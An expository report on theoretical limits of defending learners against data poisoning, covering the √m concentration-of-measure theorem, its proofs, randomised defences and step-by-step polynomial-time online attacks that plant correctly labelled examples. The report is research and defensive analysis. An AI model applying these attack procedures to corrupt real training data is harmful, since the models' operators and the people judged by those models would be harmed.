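# Limits on learning from poisoned training data: what concentration of measure proves

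## What does it mean to poison a learner?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of the examples used to train a model so that the trained model does something the attacker wants. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, mention a loan applicant who alters the records on which a bank trains its approval model, and marketers who want a language model trained on shopping forums to link their product with good experiences. A test-time attack, also called evasion, instead leaves the model unchanged and alters the input it has to classify.

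Most work on poisoning presents an attack on a particular kind of model, or a defence against such an attack. A group of theorems, most of them from 2017 to 2020, instead limits what any defence can achieve. They rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in some spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not too small. The best known implies that an attacker who replaces roughly √m of the m training examples can cause almost any failure that already had a modest chance of occurring. How serious this threat is depends on what counts as a learner, a failure and an attacker.

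### Learners and their errors

A learner, in this literature, is any procedure that takes a list of m labelled examples and returns a model. Its internals do not matter, so it may be a neural network or a lookup table. Each example pairs an instance x, such as a loan file, with a label y, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". The model, which the papers call a hypothesis and write h, gives a label to every possible instance. Standard theory assumes that the m examples are independent draws from one distribution. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) also assumes a rule c that gives the true label of each instance.

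The risk of a model is the probability that it mislabels a fresh instance from the same distribution, or Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)]. Because the training set is random, the risk of the trained model is random too, and an unlucky sample can produce a bad model. The confidence of a learner is the probability, over the draw of the training set, that the risk is at most a threshold ε. If a learner has 99% confidence at ε = 5%, about one training run in a hundred will return a model that mislabels more than 5% of fresh instances. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, requires both a small ε and high confidence.

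Chosen-instance error is the probability, over the draw of the training set, that the resulting model gets a fixed input x wrong. Two learners with the same average risk of 1% can differ greatly on this measure. One might always err on the same 1% of inputs, whatever data it receives, so its chosen-instance error is 1 on those inputs and 0 on all the others. The other's mistakes might change with the training set, so that it has a 1% chance of getting any given input wrong. Both would score the same on a benchmark, but an attacker who cares about one particular input would much prefer to face the second learner, because some honest training sets already make it err on that input.

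### A training set as a single point

We can connect poisoning to geometry by treating the whole training set as a single point. We write the set as a sequence (d₁, …, d_m), where each entry is a complete labelled example. An example may contain a photograph with millions of pixels, but it still fills only one position, so the space has m coordinates. The examples are drawn independently at random, so the point follows a product distribution, meaning that its coordinates are independent of one another.

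Distance in this space is Hamming distance, which Hanneke and colleagues define for two samples of equal size as the number of positions in which they differ. An attacker who replaces b examples moves the point by a distance of b, or less if some replacement equals the original. The size of each change doesn't matter. Retouching one pixel of a training photograph adds 1 to the distance, and so does swapping the photograph for a different one. This suits poisoning, where an attacker's effort typically depends on the number of records planted, and the complexity of the individual examples doesn't enter the calculation.

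The definition also keeps the size of the training set at m. Real attackers may add or delete records, but Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that holding the size fixed strengthens their negative results because it gives the attacker fewer options.

### The bad event and its probability

A bad event is any outcome of training that the attacker wants. Let f equal 1 on every training set that leads to the bad event and 0 on all others. The training sets with f = 1 make up the failure region, and μ is the probability that an honest training set falls inside it. If the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen input, μ is the chosen-instance error of that input. If the attacker wants a model whose risk exceeds ε, μ is one minus the confidence. The proofs also work for any other property of the trained model, so one theorem covers attacks with different aims.

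In this report's running example, a bank trains a model on m = 10,000 past loan files. One applicant, whom a correct model would refuse, has a probability μ = 0.01 of being approved when nobody tampers with the data. This means that if the bank could repeatedly collect 10,000 fresh honest files and retrain, about one model in a hundred would approve this applicant. The bank cannot determine μ for this applicant from a single trained model or from a low overall risk.

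One more quantity describes how the danger develops as data arrive. The running failure probability is the chance of the bad event given the examples seen so far, if the remaining examples are honest draws:

f̂(d₁, …, dᵢ) = E[ f(d₁, …, dᵢ, Dᵢ₊₁, …, D_m) ],

where the capital letters stand for examples still to come. Before any data arrive it equals μ. Once all m examples are in, it equals f and is therefore 0 or 1.

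The running failure probability is easy to compute for coin tosses. The smallest learning problem has one input and two possible labels, so each training example amounts to a coin toss. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) uses such a game in one of its proofs. Suppose the learner sees five tosses of a fair coin and predicts whichever face came up more often, and the bad event is that it predicts heads. Of the 32 possible sequences, 16 contain at least three heads, so μ = 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, the bad event needs at least two heads in the remaining four tosses. Of the 16 equally likely continuations, one has no heads and four have exactly one, so the other 11 produce the bad event and the running failure probability rises to 11/16. The table shows how this probability changes over one full sequence.

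| Tosses so far | Heads still needed | Running failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 5 | 16/32 = 0.50 |
| H | 2 of 4 | 11/16 ≈ 0.69 |
| H T | 2 of 3 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| H T T | 2 of 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| H T T H | 1 of 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| H T T H H | none | 1 |

Before each honest toss, the running failure probability equals the average of the values it may take afterwards. After one head, for instance, it is 11/16, the average of 7/8 (if the next toss is a head) and 1/2 (if it is a tail). Honest data therefore leave the failure probability unchanged on average, while an attacker tries to raise it.

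### What the attacker may do

The learner and the data distribution determine the failure region. But the papers differ in what they allow the attacker to do, so two theorems that look alike may concern attackers of very different strength.

The tampering budget limits how many examples the attacker may replace. A maximum budget of b applies to every training set, while an average budget of b allows more replacements on some sets if there are fewer on others. In the coin game, a sequence with two heads is at Hamming distance 1 from the failure region, a sequence with one head is at distance 2, and five tails is at distance 3. An attacker who sees all five tosses and may replace at most one succeeds on the 26 of 32 sequences that have at least two heads, which raises the chance of the bad event from 50% to 81%. An attacker with an average budget of 23/32 ≈ 0.72 tosses can make the bad event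 certain, but must replace three tosses when all five come up tails. Some papers state the budget as a share η of the training set, so η = 1% of the bank's files means 100 files.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker may use false labels. A correct-label attack inserts only examples whose labels are true; the 2018 concentration paper calls such attacks plausible, and others call them clean-label. The bank's attacker may swap one file for that of another borrower who really did repay, but may not record a default as a repayment. The attacker still has many options. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) observes that the attacker can submit the same true example repeatedly, which shrinks the effective sample size, or choose true examples that exploit the learner's weaknesses. The attacker can also always claim that a planted example came from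 the honest source. Definitions differ on which true examples are allowed. The p-tampering paper requires every substitute to be an example that honest sampling could have produced, while Hanneke and colleagues describe a line of work in which the attacker may add an unlimited number of correctly labelled examples, however odd.

An offline attacker sees the whole training set before changing anything, while an online attacker must decide about each example without knowing the later ones, which is closer to the situation of a system that learns from a stream. Against the majority vote, an online attacker with one replacement can turn the first tail into a head. All tails count alike, so this works exactly as often as the offline attack. For most learners, some examples matter more than others, so an online attacker may use up its replacements early and have none left for a decisive example.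 The running failure probability is the natural guide to when to use a replacement.

In p-tampering, the attacker cannot choose which examples to control. Each example falls under the attacker's control independently with probability p, and the attacker may use only correct labels. If the coin attacker controls one random toss out of five, it sets that toss to heads and succeeds when at least two of the other four are heads. This happens with probability 11/16, or 69%, compared with 81% for an attacker who picks the toss. With p = 1%, the bank's attacker controls 100 random files, give or take ten.

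Attacks also differ in whether they target one input or the model's overall performance. In the targeted game that Chornomaz and colleagues analyse, the adversary first picks a data distribution, from which a training sample and a target example are drawn at random. The adversary sees both and changes up to a share η of the sample. The learner trains on the changed sample and has to label the target, but does not know which input it is. The loan applicant is a targeted attacker, since applicants know their own files. An untargeted attacker wants to raise the risk, so it has to cause errors on inputs not chosen in advance.

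Hanneke and colleagues note that the earlier general results show how to amplify the error on a specific input, say from 0.01 to 0.5, but leave open what fraction of inputs is vulnerable to this. If μ = 0.01 for 1% of applicants and μ = 0 for everyone else, the learner is vulnerable to the bank's attacker only if the attacker is one of that 1%.

Many learners use random numbers, for example to set initial weights or to pick subsamples. The same training set can then lead to different models, so f becomes a probability between 0 and 1. Chornomaz and colleagues distinguish private randomness, which the attacker cannot see, from public randomness, which the attacker sees before choosing the replacements. Suppose the bank's learner trains on a random tenth of its files. An attacker who replaces 100 files without seeing the random bits can expect about 10 to be used in training, while one who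 sees them can make sure that all 100 are. The 2018 concentration theorems assume a deterministic learner. For a randomised one, they cover bad events that depend directly on the training data, such as "this training set gives the applicant a better than even chance of approval".

### From malicious noise to every learner

All these models descend from the malicious noise that Valiant (1985) added to his theory of learning in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*. As Kearns and Li describe it in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, each time the learner requests an example, there is a fixed, independent probability that an adversary supplies it instead. The adversary has unlimited computing power, knows the true concept, the distributions and the learner's current internal state, and may supply anything, including false labels. Kearns and Li proved an upper bound on the error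 rate that any learner can tolerate under such noise. Their proof uses wrong labels and a specially constructed data distribution to make two candidate concepts indistinguishable to the learner.

Security researchers later took up the idea under the name poisoning and designed attacks on particular learners, such as support vector machines. Such an attack shows a weakness in one algorithm, but a better algorithm might resist it. In 2017 Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that p-tampering can raise the error of any deterministic learner on a target input, provided the learner already had a non-negligible chance of error there.

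Kearns and Li had also proved a result about every learner, but the new attacker needs less than theirs did. It uses only correct labels and takes the data distribution as it comes, so a defender cannot dismiss the hard case as artificial. The result does require μ to be above zero before the attack begins. The details of the learner enter these proofs only through the failure region and its probability.

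## Why can changing about √m examples bring about almost any bad outcome?

In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically misses 5,000 by about 50, which is half the square root of the number of tosses. More generally, if a number depends on m independent examples, and changing any one example shifts it by at most 1, it rarely lands more than a few multiples of √m from its average. The number of examples an attacker must replace to make training fail is such a number. It is zero for every honest training set that already fails. If a modest share of honest training sets fail, zero can't be far from the average, so the attacker needs to replace at most a small multiple of √m examples on average.

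### The theorem

Mahloujifar and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem, which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in 2019. Suppose a deterministic learner trains on m independent examples, and the bad event has probability μ > 0 when nobody tampers with the data. Then:

- For any γ between 0 and 1, an attacker who replaces at most √(m · ln(1/(μγ))) examples can raise the probability of the bad event to at least 1 − γ.
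- An attacker who replaces an average of √(m · ln(1/μ) / 2) examples can make the bad event certain.

Both attacks use only correctly labeled examples. The number γ is the share of honest training sets on which the attacker gives up because the failure region is too far away.

For the bank, m = 10,000 and μ = 0.01. With γ = 0.01, ln(1/(μγ)) = ln(10,000) ≈ 9.21, so an attacker can raise the applicant's chance of approval from 1% to 99% by replacing at most √(10,000 × 9.21) ≈ 303 files, about 3% of the total. To make approval certain, the attacker needs about √(10,000 × 4.61 / 2) ≈ 152 replacements on average.

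### The proof

Let F be the failure region, and let Δ(T) be the smallest number of examples an attacker must replace in the training set T to reach F. Then Δ(T) = 0 exactly when T is already in F.

Replacing one example changes Δ by at most 1. If T and T′ differ in a single example, an attacker who holds T′ can replace that example to get T, then make the Δ(T) replacements that lead from T to the bad outcome. So Δ(T′) ≤ Δ(T) + 1, and by symmetry Δ(T) ≤ Δ(T′) + 1.

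The proof now needs McDiarmid's inequality, named after Colin McDiarmid. Let g be any function of m independent examples that changes by at most 1 when one example changes, and let a be its average. Then for every t ≥ 0,

Pr[g ≥ a + t] ≤ e^(−2t²/m) and Pr[g ≤ a − t] ≤ e^(−2t²/m).

We can prove this by revealing the examples one at a time and tracking the expected value of g given the examples seen so far, if the rest are honest draws. This expectation starts at a and ends at g. Like the running failure probability, it stays the same on average with each honest example. Because one example can change g by at most 1, the values the expectation may take after the next example span a range of at most 1. Hoeffding's lemma states that a random step X with mean zero and a range of at most 1 satisfies E[e^(sX)] ≤ e^(s²/8) for every number s. Combining the m steps gives E[e^(s(g−a))] ≤ e^(s²m/8).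 For positive s, e^(s(g−a)) is at least e^(st) whenever g − a is at least t, so the probability that g − a reaches t is at most e^(s²m/8 − st). Choosing s = 4t/m minimizes this bound, making it e^(−2t²/m). Applying the argument to −g gives the other half.

We can now bound the average distance a from an honest training set to F. Every training set in F has Δ = 0, which is a below the average. Putting t = a in the lower-tail bound gives

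μ = Pr[Δ = 0] ≤ e^(−2a²/m), and therefore a ≤ √(m · ln(1/μ) / 2).

This proves the average-budget half of the theorem. The attacker looks at the honest training set, finds the nearest failing set and submits that instead. The attack always succeeds and replaces a examples on average. For the bank, if the average distance were above 152, honest data would produce the bad approval less than 1% of the time.

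For the maximum budget, we use the upper tail. The probability that Δ exceeds its average by t or more is at most e^(−2t²/m), which equals γ when t = √(m · ln(1/γ) / 2). So a budget of

√(m · ln(1/μ) / 2) + √(m · ln(1/γ) / 2)

is enough on all but a share γ of honest training sets. This is never more than the budget in the theorem. If we write A for ln(1/μ) and G for ln(1/γ), the square of the sum is m·((A + G)/2 + √(AG)), and √(AG) is at most (A + G)/2. The two budgets are equal when μ = γ, as in the bank example, where the sum is 152 + 152 (or 303 before rounding).

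Posobin and Shen (2018), in *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension*, use the same argument for an unrelated problem about strings of bits. They state the result in a symmetric form, in which the distance between any two sets of probability μ and γ is at most the sum above. Information theorists call this the blowing-up lemma, and earlier proofs of it were harder. In the bank's case, any set of "safe" training files with a probability of at least 1% contains a file within 303 replacements of one that leads to the bad approval.

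The attacker doesn't need to mislabel any examples. Mahloujifar and colleagues measure distance only among sequences of correctly labelled examples, so honest sampling could have produced the failing set that the attacker submits. This also limits how much screening can help. Suppose the bank discards any batch of 10,000 files that looks suspicious, and this rule discards at most 0.5% of honest batches. Honest sampling then still has at least a 0.5% chance of producing a batch that passes the screen and leads to the bad approval. The theorem applies to these batches with μ = 0.005, and the maximum number of files the attacker needs to change rises only from 303 to 315.

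The proof requires the examples to be independent, although they need not all come from the same distribution. If the 10,000 files were copies of a single random file, an attacker might have to replace all of them to change the outcome.

### Talagrand's inequality

Mahloujifar and colleagues themselves use McDiarmid's inequality only for the average budget. For the maximum budget they cite a result that Michel Talagrand proved in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*. In the present notation, it is

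Pr[Δ ≥ k] ≤ (1/μ) · e^(−k²/m).

Setting the right-hand side equal to γ and solving for k gives √(m · ln(1/(μγ))). Talagrand's proof adds one example at a time. An attacker can either keep the last example, and then must reach a failing set that contains it, or use one replacement to choose it freely. Talagrand uses the result for the shorter sequence to bound the number of replacements each option needs, then shows that the better option, averaged over the last example, satisfies the inequality for the longer sequence.

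The same work contains a sharper version:

Pr[Δ ≥ k] ≤ exp(−(2/m) · (k − √(m · ln(1/μ) / 2))²),

which holds once k is at least √(m · ln(1/μ) / 2). Solving this for k gives the sum of two square roots from the McDiarmid proof. Talagrand remarks that it is exactly the best bound anyone had proved by martingales, the technique of following a running expectation. The poisoning theorem therefore doesn't need anything deeper than McDiarmid's inequality. Confusingly, the result that mathematicians usually call Talagrand's concentration inequality is a different theorem, as *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) explains. That theorem measures distance in another way, and Talagrand thought that martingales could not prove it.

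### Larger training sets and rarer failures

If the bank trains on m = 1,000,000 files and μ stays at 1%, the maximum budget for 99% success is about 3,035 and the average budget for certain success is about 1,517. A hundred times more data requires only ten times more replacements, so the share of files that the attacker must replace falls from 3% to 0.3%. An attacker who can plant 0.5% of all files can make 50 replacements among 10,000 files, for which the theorem gives no guarantee at μ = 1%. Among a million files, the same attacker can make 5,000, which exceeds both budgets. Collecting more data helps against such an attacker only if it also makes μ much smaller.

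The budget grows slowly as failures become rarer, because it depends on the failure probability μ only through the square root of a logarithm. The table gives the budgets for m = 10,000 files, where the maximum budgets are for 99% success.

| Failure probability μ without an attack | Average budget, certain success | Maximum budget, theorem | Maximum budget, two McDiarmid terms |
|---|---|---|---|
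| 10% | 107 | 263 | 259 |
| 1% | 152 | 303 | 303 |
| one in a million | 263 | 429 | 415 |
| one in a trillion | 372 | 568 | 523 |
| e^(−100), about 4 × 10^(−44) | 707 | 1,023 | 859 |
| e^(−1,000) | 2,236 | 3,170 | 2,388 |

If the bank makes the bad approval 10,000 times rarer, from one in a hundred to one in a million, the attacker needs only about 40% more replacements. The protection becomes substantial only when μ shrinks exponentially with the size of the training set. If μ = e^(−m/10), as in the last row, the average budget is about 22% of the data however large m is. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that whenever μ shrinks more slowly than exponentially, the budget is a share of the data that shrinks toward zero as m grows. Some learners have exponentially small failure probabilities, and the theorem does not rule out that they can resist the attack.

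### A learner that forces the attacker to make √m changes

The theorem gives an upper limit on how many examples the attacker needs to replace, and some learners are far easier to attack. If the bank's learner approved the applicant whenever the first file in the list had some property that 1% of files share, replacing that one file would always be enough. No proof can rule out, for every data distribution and an arbitrary constant multiplying √m, a better learner that forces the attacker to replace far more than √m examples while keeping μ at 1%. But coin tosses show that √m is the right order.

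Suppose each of 10,000 loan files has a serial number that is equally likely to be odd or even, and the learner approves the applicant whenever at least 5,117 of the numbers are odd. This rule is unrealistic, but a learner can be any procedure. The number of odd serial numbers has an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, so honest data lead to approval, the bad outcome here, about 1% of the time. Each replaced file raises the count by at most 1, so an attacker needs 117 replacements when the count is 5,000, and about 117 on average. To succeed on 99% of training sets, the attacker must handle counts as low as 4,884, which takes 233 replacements. No attack can do this with fewer, because only the count affects the outcome.

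The corresponding budgets from the theorem are 152 and 303, about 30% higher. The gap comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the probability of 117 or more surplus odd numbers at 6.5%, while the true figure is about 1%. The gap is larger in the five-toss game from the previous section, where the theorem's average budget is about 1.3 tosses and the attacker needs 0.72. The bound is more accurate for rarer failures. When honest data reach the threshold only once in a million times, the average distance in the serial-number example is about 238, and the theorem gives 263.

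The distances in this example are multiples of the standard deviation, √m/2, so they grow in proportion to √m, the fastest rate the theorem allows. With a million files and a 1% failure probability, the attacker needs about 1,163 replacements on average, and 2,326 to succeed 99% of the time.

When the data are fair coin tosses, no learner with a failure region of the same size is harder to attack than this one. This follows from Harper's theorem, which Posobin and Shen use to motivate their own result. The theorem shows that, among sets of bit strings of a given size, a Hamming ball (all strings within some distance of a centre) has the smallest neighbourhood at every distance. The strings with at least 5,117 odd entries form such a ball, centred on the string in which every entry is odd, so any other failure region of the same size is at least as easy to reach. The theorem does not cover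 whether examples more complicated than fair coins could resist attack better, though Talagrand called the fair coin "intuitively" the worst case.

### Lower confidence or one wrong answer

Mahloujifar and colleagues state the theorem for two different aims of the attacker, one of which is to lower the learner's confidence. Suppose the bank has 99% confidence that its model will mislabel at most 5% of new applicants. An attacker can reduce that confidence to 1% by replacing at most 303 files, or to zero by replacing an average of 152.

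The damage may be small, because the proof only guarantees that the attack pushes the risk above 5%. The poisoned model might mislabel 5.1% of applicants. If the attacker wants a model that is wrong 20% of the time, μ becomes the probability that unpoisoned data produce a model that bad. For a reasonable learner this probability may be extremely small, and the smaller it is, the more examples the attacker has to change.

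The other version concerns chosen-instance error, which has no degrees because the model either approves the applicant or does not. The paper gives its average budget as √(m · ln(1/μ)), without the division by 2, which would be 215 files for the bank. But the authors say that the proof for confidence carries over directly, and that proof gives 152.

Mahloujifar and colleagues consider the damage to chosen-instance error more devastating than the damage to confidence. Standard learning theory can often guarantee a confidence extremely close to 1, but the error rates it guarantees usually shrink only polynomially in m. If a learner's chosen-instance error on some input is 1/m, which is one in 10,000 for the bank, an attacker needs to replace at most 372 files to succeed with 99% probability. The attack is specific to that input, however, and the theorem does not guarantee that the replacements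 that get one applicant approved will also work for a second.

### Randomised learners

The proof divides training sets into those that produce the bad outcome and those that do not, so it needs a deterministic learner. With a randomised learner, f is the probability of the bad outcome for a given training set, and μ is the average of f over honest training sets. Suppose the bank's learner ignores its data and approves the applicant with probability 1%. Then f = 1% on every training set, and an attacker cannot raise it even by replacing all 10,000 files.

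The theorem still covers bad events defined on the training data, such as the applicant having a better than even chance of approval. If one honest training set in a thousand gives the applicant that chance, then μ = 0.001, and an attacker can always produce such a set by replacing about 186 examples on average. Even then, the applicant's chance of approval may be barely above 50%.

A useful learner has to use its data, so the question is how well randomness can protect it. Chornomaz and colleagues study this with a coin-guessing problem that Hanneke and colleagues introduced. It is the targeted game described earlier, played with a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. The learner trains on n tosses and has to predict one more. The attacker may have changed a share η of the training tosses.

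Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 1 in this kind of problem, with η of order 1/√n. The √m theorem gives a short explanation. Any sensible learner almost always predicts tails when p is near 0 and heads when p is near 1. The probability that it predicts heads varies continuously with p, so it is exactly 1/2 for some p in between. At that p, the events "predicts heads" and "predicts tails" each have μ = 1/2, and the attacker can push the prediction towards whichever is wrong. With n = 10,000, the two McDiarmid terms add up to about 211, so changing about 2.1% of the tosses raises the error from 50% to at least 99%.

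A randomised learner can avoid this by changing its prediction gradually. Suppose it predicts tails when less than 40% of the tosses are heads, heads when more than 60% are, and in between predicts heads with a probability that rises evenly from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes 1% of the tosses moves the share of heads by at most one percentage point, so the probability of predicting heads moves by at most five points. Changing 211 tosses adds only about 11 percentage points to the error.

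This reduces the learner's ordinary accuracy. If p = 55%, the best strategy is always to predict heads, but this learner does so only about 75% of the time, which adds 2.5 points to its error. A narrower band would add less error but make the attack more effective. If the band extends a distance w on either side of one half, the attack adds at most about η/(2w) to the error and the gradual change adds at most about w/4. The sum is smallest when w = √(2η), where it equals √(η/2), or about 7 points for η = 1%.

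Chornomaz and colleagues prove that this square-root dependence is the best possible, and they extend it beyond coins. Let d be the VC dimension of a class of models, meaning the size of the largest set of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. In the agnostic setting, where the class may contain no perfect model, their randomised learner has an error at most about √(dη) above that of the best model in the class, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can guarantee a substantially smaller excess. For the coin, any learner that does well without an attack must go from mostly predicting tails to mostly predicting heads as p crosses a band of width about 2√η. Somewhere in that band, a shift of order η in p must change the learner's probability of predicting heads by order √η, and the attacker chooses p there.

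Their learner chooses a model at random, and the probability of choosing each model falls exponentially with the number of mistakes that model makes on the training data. Altering a few examples changes these probabilities only slightly. The idea comes from differential privacy, which requires that changing one record should barely affect an algorithm's output.

So an attack with η = 1/√n, which ruins deterministic learners, adds only about n^(−1/4) error for a coin. That is 10% at n = 10,000 and tends to zero as n grows. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody had already shown in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) that a broad range of learnable classes stay learnable when the attacker can change only a vanishing share of the data and does not know the learner's random bits.

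Chornomaz and colleagues show that the protection can survive even if the attacker sees the random bits, which make the learner deterministic from the attacker's point of view. The attacker has to fix p before the learner draws those bits, and so cannot choose the value of p at which that particular deterministic learner is evenly balanced. Their construction works for any randomised learner. In the coin problem, the learner can draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and predict heads if the original probability of heads is at least u. An attacker who knows u and can move the probability by five points changes the outcome only if u lies within five points of it, in the right direction. This happens at most 5% of the time, so the attacker does no better than without seeing u.

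### What the attacker must know

The theorem assumes an offline attacker, who sees the whole training set before choosing what to change. The attacker must also know exactly how the learner turns a training set into a model, which inputs can occur, and how to label them correctly. In the chosen-instance version, the attacker must also know the target input. An applicant who files one false record with the bank knows almost none of this.

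Even an attacker with all this knowledge must still find a failing training set. The proof shows that one lies within 303 replacements of almost every honest set, but it gives no method for finding it. There are about 10^588 ways to choose 303 files out of 10,000, the attacker must also decide what to replace them with, and checking each candidate may require training a model on it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) later described attacks that run in polynomial time, which weakens a defender's hope that the failing set is too hard to find.

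## Can such an attack run in polynomial time, without seeing later examples?

Almost every honest training set lies close to one that produces the bad event, but an attacker still has to find that nearby set. If every search for one took exponential time, the attacks that the √m theorem proves to exist would pose little threat in practice, just as a password protects an account because finding it takes too long. Computer scientists usually call a search feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

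Polynomial-time attacks exist for a large class of failures, so defenders cannot rely on computational hardness. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) described one that works when the failure is already fairly common. *Computational Concentration of Measure* extended it to every failure with a non-negligible probability, meaning at least 1/m^k for some fixed k. The extended attack relies on computational concentration, which means that in a product space an efficient algorithm can move almost every point into any set that is not too small by changing only a few coordinates. Both attacks process the examples in order without looking ahead, because both grew out of research on a game in which messages arrive in order.

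### Collective coin flipping

In collective coin flipping, n parties want to produce one random bit that all of them accept. Each party announces a message, and a public rule turns the messages into a 0 or a 1. An attacker who prefers one outcome can corrupt some of the parties and choose their messages. In the standard version of the problem, which Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced in 1985, everyone hears every message, so the honest parties cannot protect themselves with secrets.

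Training a model has the same structure:

| Coin flipping | Training |
|---|---|
| Party i | Position i in the training set |
| The message of party i | The labelled example dᵢ |
| The public rule | The learner, followed by a check for the bad event |
| The output 1 | The bad event |
| The chance of a 1 when all parties are honest | μ |
| Corrupting a party | Replacing one example |

An attack that can force a 1 under every public rule is therefore an attack on every deterministic learner.

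The simplest rule is a majority vote over fair coin tosses. With 10,000 parties, an attacker who can change 5 tosses raises the chance of a 1 from 50% to only about 54%, but one who can change 100 raises it to about 98%. Ben-Or and Linial showed that a majority vote among n parties withstands roughly √n corruptions, even if the attacker chooses which parties to corrupt as the messages come in, and they conjectured that no rule does better.

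David Lichtenstein, Linial and Michael Saks proved the conjecture in 1989 for protocols in which each party sends a single bit. A training example carries far more than one bit, so applying the result to poisoning requires a version for long messages. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park (2015) proved such a version for symmetric protocols in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*. Tauman Kalai, Komargodski and Raz (2018) proved it for every protocol in which each party sends one message of any length, in *A Lower Bound for Adaptively-Secure Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols*. Majority is therefore optimal among these one-message protocols, up to factors polylogarithmic in n.

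These bounds assume that the attacker can choose which parties to corrupt as the protocol runs. Better rules exist if it must choose them in advance. *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (2019) recounts that Ajtai and Linial used a random construction to find a rule that withstands fixed coalitions of order n/log² n parties, far more than the roughly √n that majority withstands.

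### Deciding before or after seeing an example

In the model of Tauman Kalai and colleagues, the attacker must corrupt a party before hearing its message. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced a stronger attacker, who hears the message first and then decides whether to replace it. In the bank's case, someone with write access to the loan database is the stronger kind, because they can read each file before deciding whether to replace it. Someone who bribes borrowers is the weaker kind, since they have to choose the borrowers before learning what their files would have contained.

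Whether the attacker sees each file before deciding to replace it can determine whether the attack works. Suppose the bank's learner approves the applicant unless the training set contains a rare kind of file, which makes up about one in 14,400 files. Among 10,000 honest files, the rare kind is absent half the time, so μ = 1/2. An attacker who looks first can replace every rare file that turns up. This always succeeds and takes 0.69 replacements on average, and a limit of three replacements is enough 99.4% of the time. An attacker who must decide first doesn't know which files will be rare. Replacing 200 files raises the chance of approval from 50% to only 50.7%, and replacing 5,000 raises it to only 71%.

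The same attacker could easily force a refusal by planting one rare file. Tauman Kalai and colleagues therefore guarantee only that an attacker who decides first can push the outcome in one of the two directions, and the protocol determines which. That is enough to show that a coin-flipping protocol is unsafe. But a poisoning attacker wants one particular outcome, so Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had to let it see each example before deciding.

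The distinction disappears if every message is a fair coin toss, because the attacker can tell whether a toss matters without seeing how it lands. Before each toss, the probability of failure given the messages so far is the average of its two possible values afterwards, so heads and tails change it by the same amount in opposite directions.

Tauman Kalai and colleagues' attack on long messages also takes exponential time, because it is defined over the whole tree of possible message sequences. But they gave a simpler proof of the 1989 result for single bits, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted the attack from that proof to training examples.

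### An attack that adds up small gains

Suppose the first i − 1 files are final and file i has just arrived. The attacker of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates the running failure probability f̂. To do this, it completes the training set many times with fresh honest files, trains the learner on each completed set and counts how often the bad event occurs. With 2,500 completions, the standard error is at most one percentage point.
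2. It looks for a good replacement. It draws a batch of honest files, estimates f̂ with each of them in position i and keeps the best one.
3. It compares the effects with a threshold τ. If the best candidate would raise f̂ by at least τ, the attacker inserts it, whatever the actual file contains. Otherwise, if the actual file would lower f̂ by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with the candidate. In all other cases the actual file stays.

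Every candidate comes from the honest source, so the attack uses only true labels. The attacker needs a supply of correctly labelled examples, a way to run the learner and a test for the bad event, but doesn't need to know how the learner works. If the bad event is the model having high risk, the attacker has to estimate that risk by testing the model on fresh examples. The theorem on confidence therefore starts from the probability that the risk reaches ε, but guarantees a poisoned model whose risk reaches the slightly lower threshold of 0.99ε.

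Honest files leave f̂ unchanged on average. Each replacement leaves it at least τ higher than it would otherwise have been, because the attacker either gains at least τ or avoids a loss of at least τ. Since f̂ starts at μ and cannot end above 1, the expected number of replacements is at most (1 − μ)/τ.

The attack fails only if the files that the attacker keeps drag f̂ all the way from μ to 0. Each of them moves f̂ by less than τ, and on average they do not lower it. Azuma's inequality, which applies the martingale argument from the proof of McDiarmid's inequality to any sequence of bounded steps of this kind, shows that such a fall has a probability of at most e^(−μ²/(2mτ²)). A smaller τ makes the attack more reliable but also uses more replacements. If the attacker accepts a failure rate of γ, it can set τ = μ/√(2m · ln(1/γ)). After allowing for errors in the estimates, Mahloujifar and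 Mahmoody obtain an average budget of

(2/μ) · √(m · ln(2/γ)).

For the bank, with m = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 921 files if μ = 50%. At μ = 1% it is about 46,000 files, more than four times as many as the bank has. The bound is meaningful only when μ is above 4.6%. In general, μ must exceed log m/√m by a factor that grows with m, a restriction the existence theorem does not have. The polynomial-time attack therefore did not cover a learner with a chosen-instance error of 1/m, and a defender could still hope that computational hardness would protect such a learner.

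The fixed threshold causes the problem. Suppose f̂ is 0.4% and τ is 0.5 percentage points. If the next file makes the bad event impossible, f̂ falls by only 0.4 points, so the attacker keeps the file and can no longer succeed. To avoid this, the attacker needs a τ far below μ, but then it has to replace files constantly.

### An attack that multiplies them

*Computational Concentration of Measure* solves this problem by judging each change relative to the current value of f̂. Omid Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody call their algorithm MUCIO, short for "multiplicative conditional influence optimizer". For a small number λ, the rule is:

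- If the best candidate would multiply f̂ by at least e^λ, insert it.
- Otherwise, if the actual file would multiply f̂ by e^(−λ) or less, replace it with the best candidate.
- Otherwise, keep the actual file.

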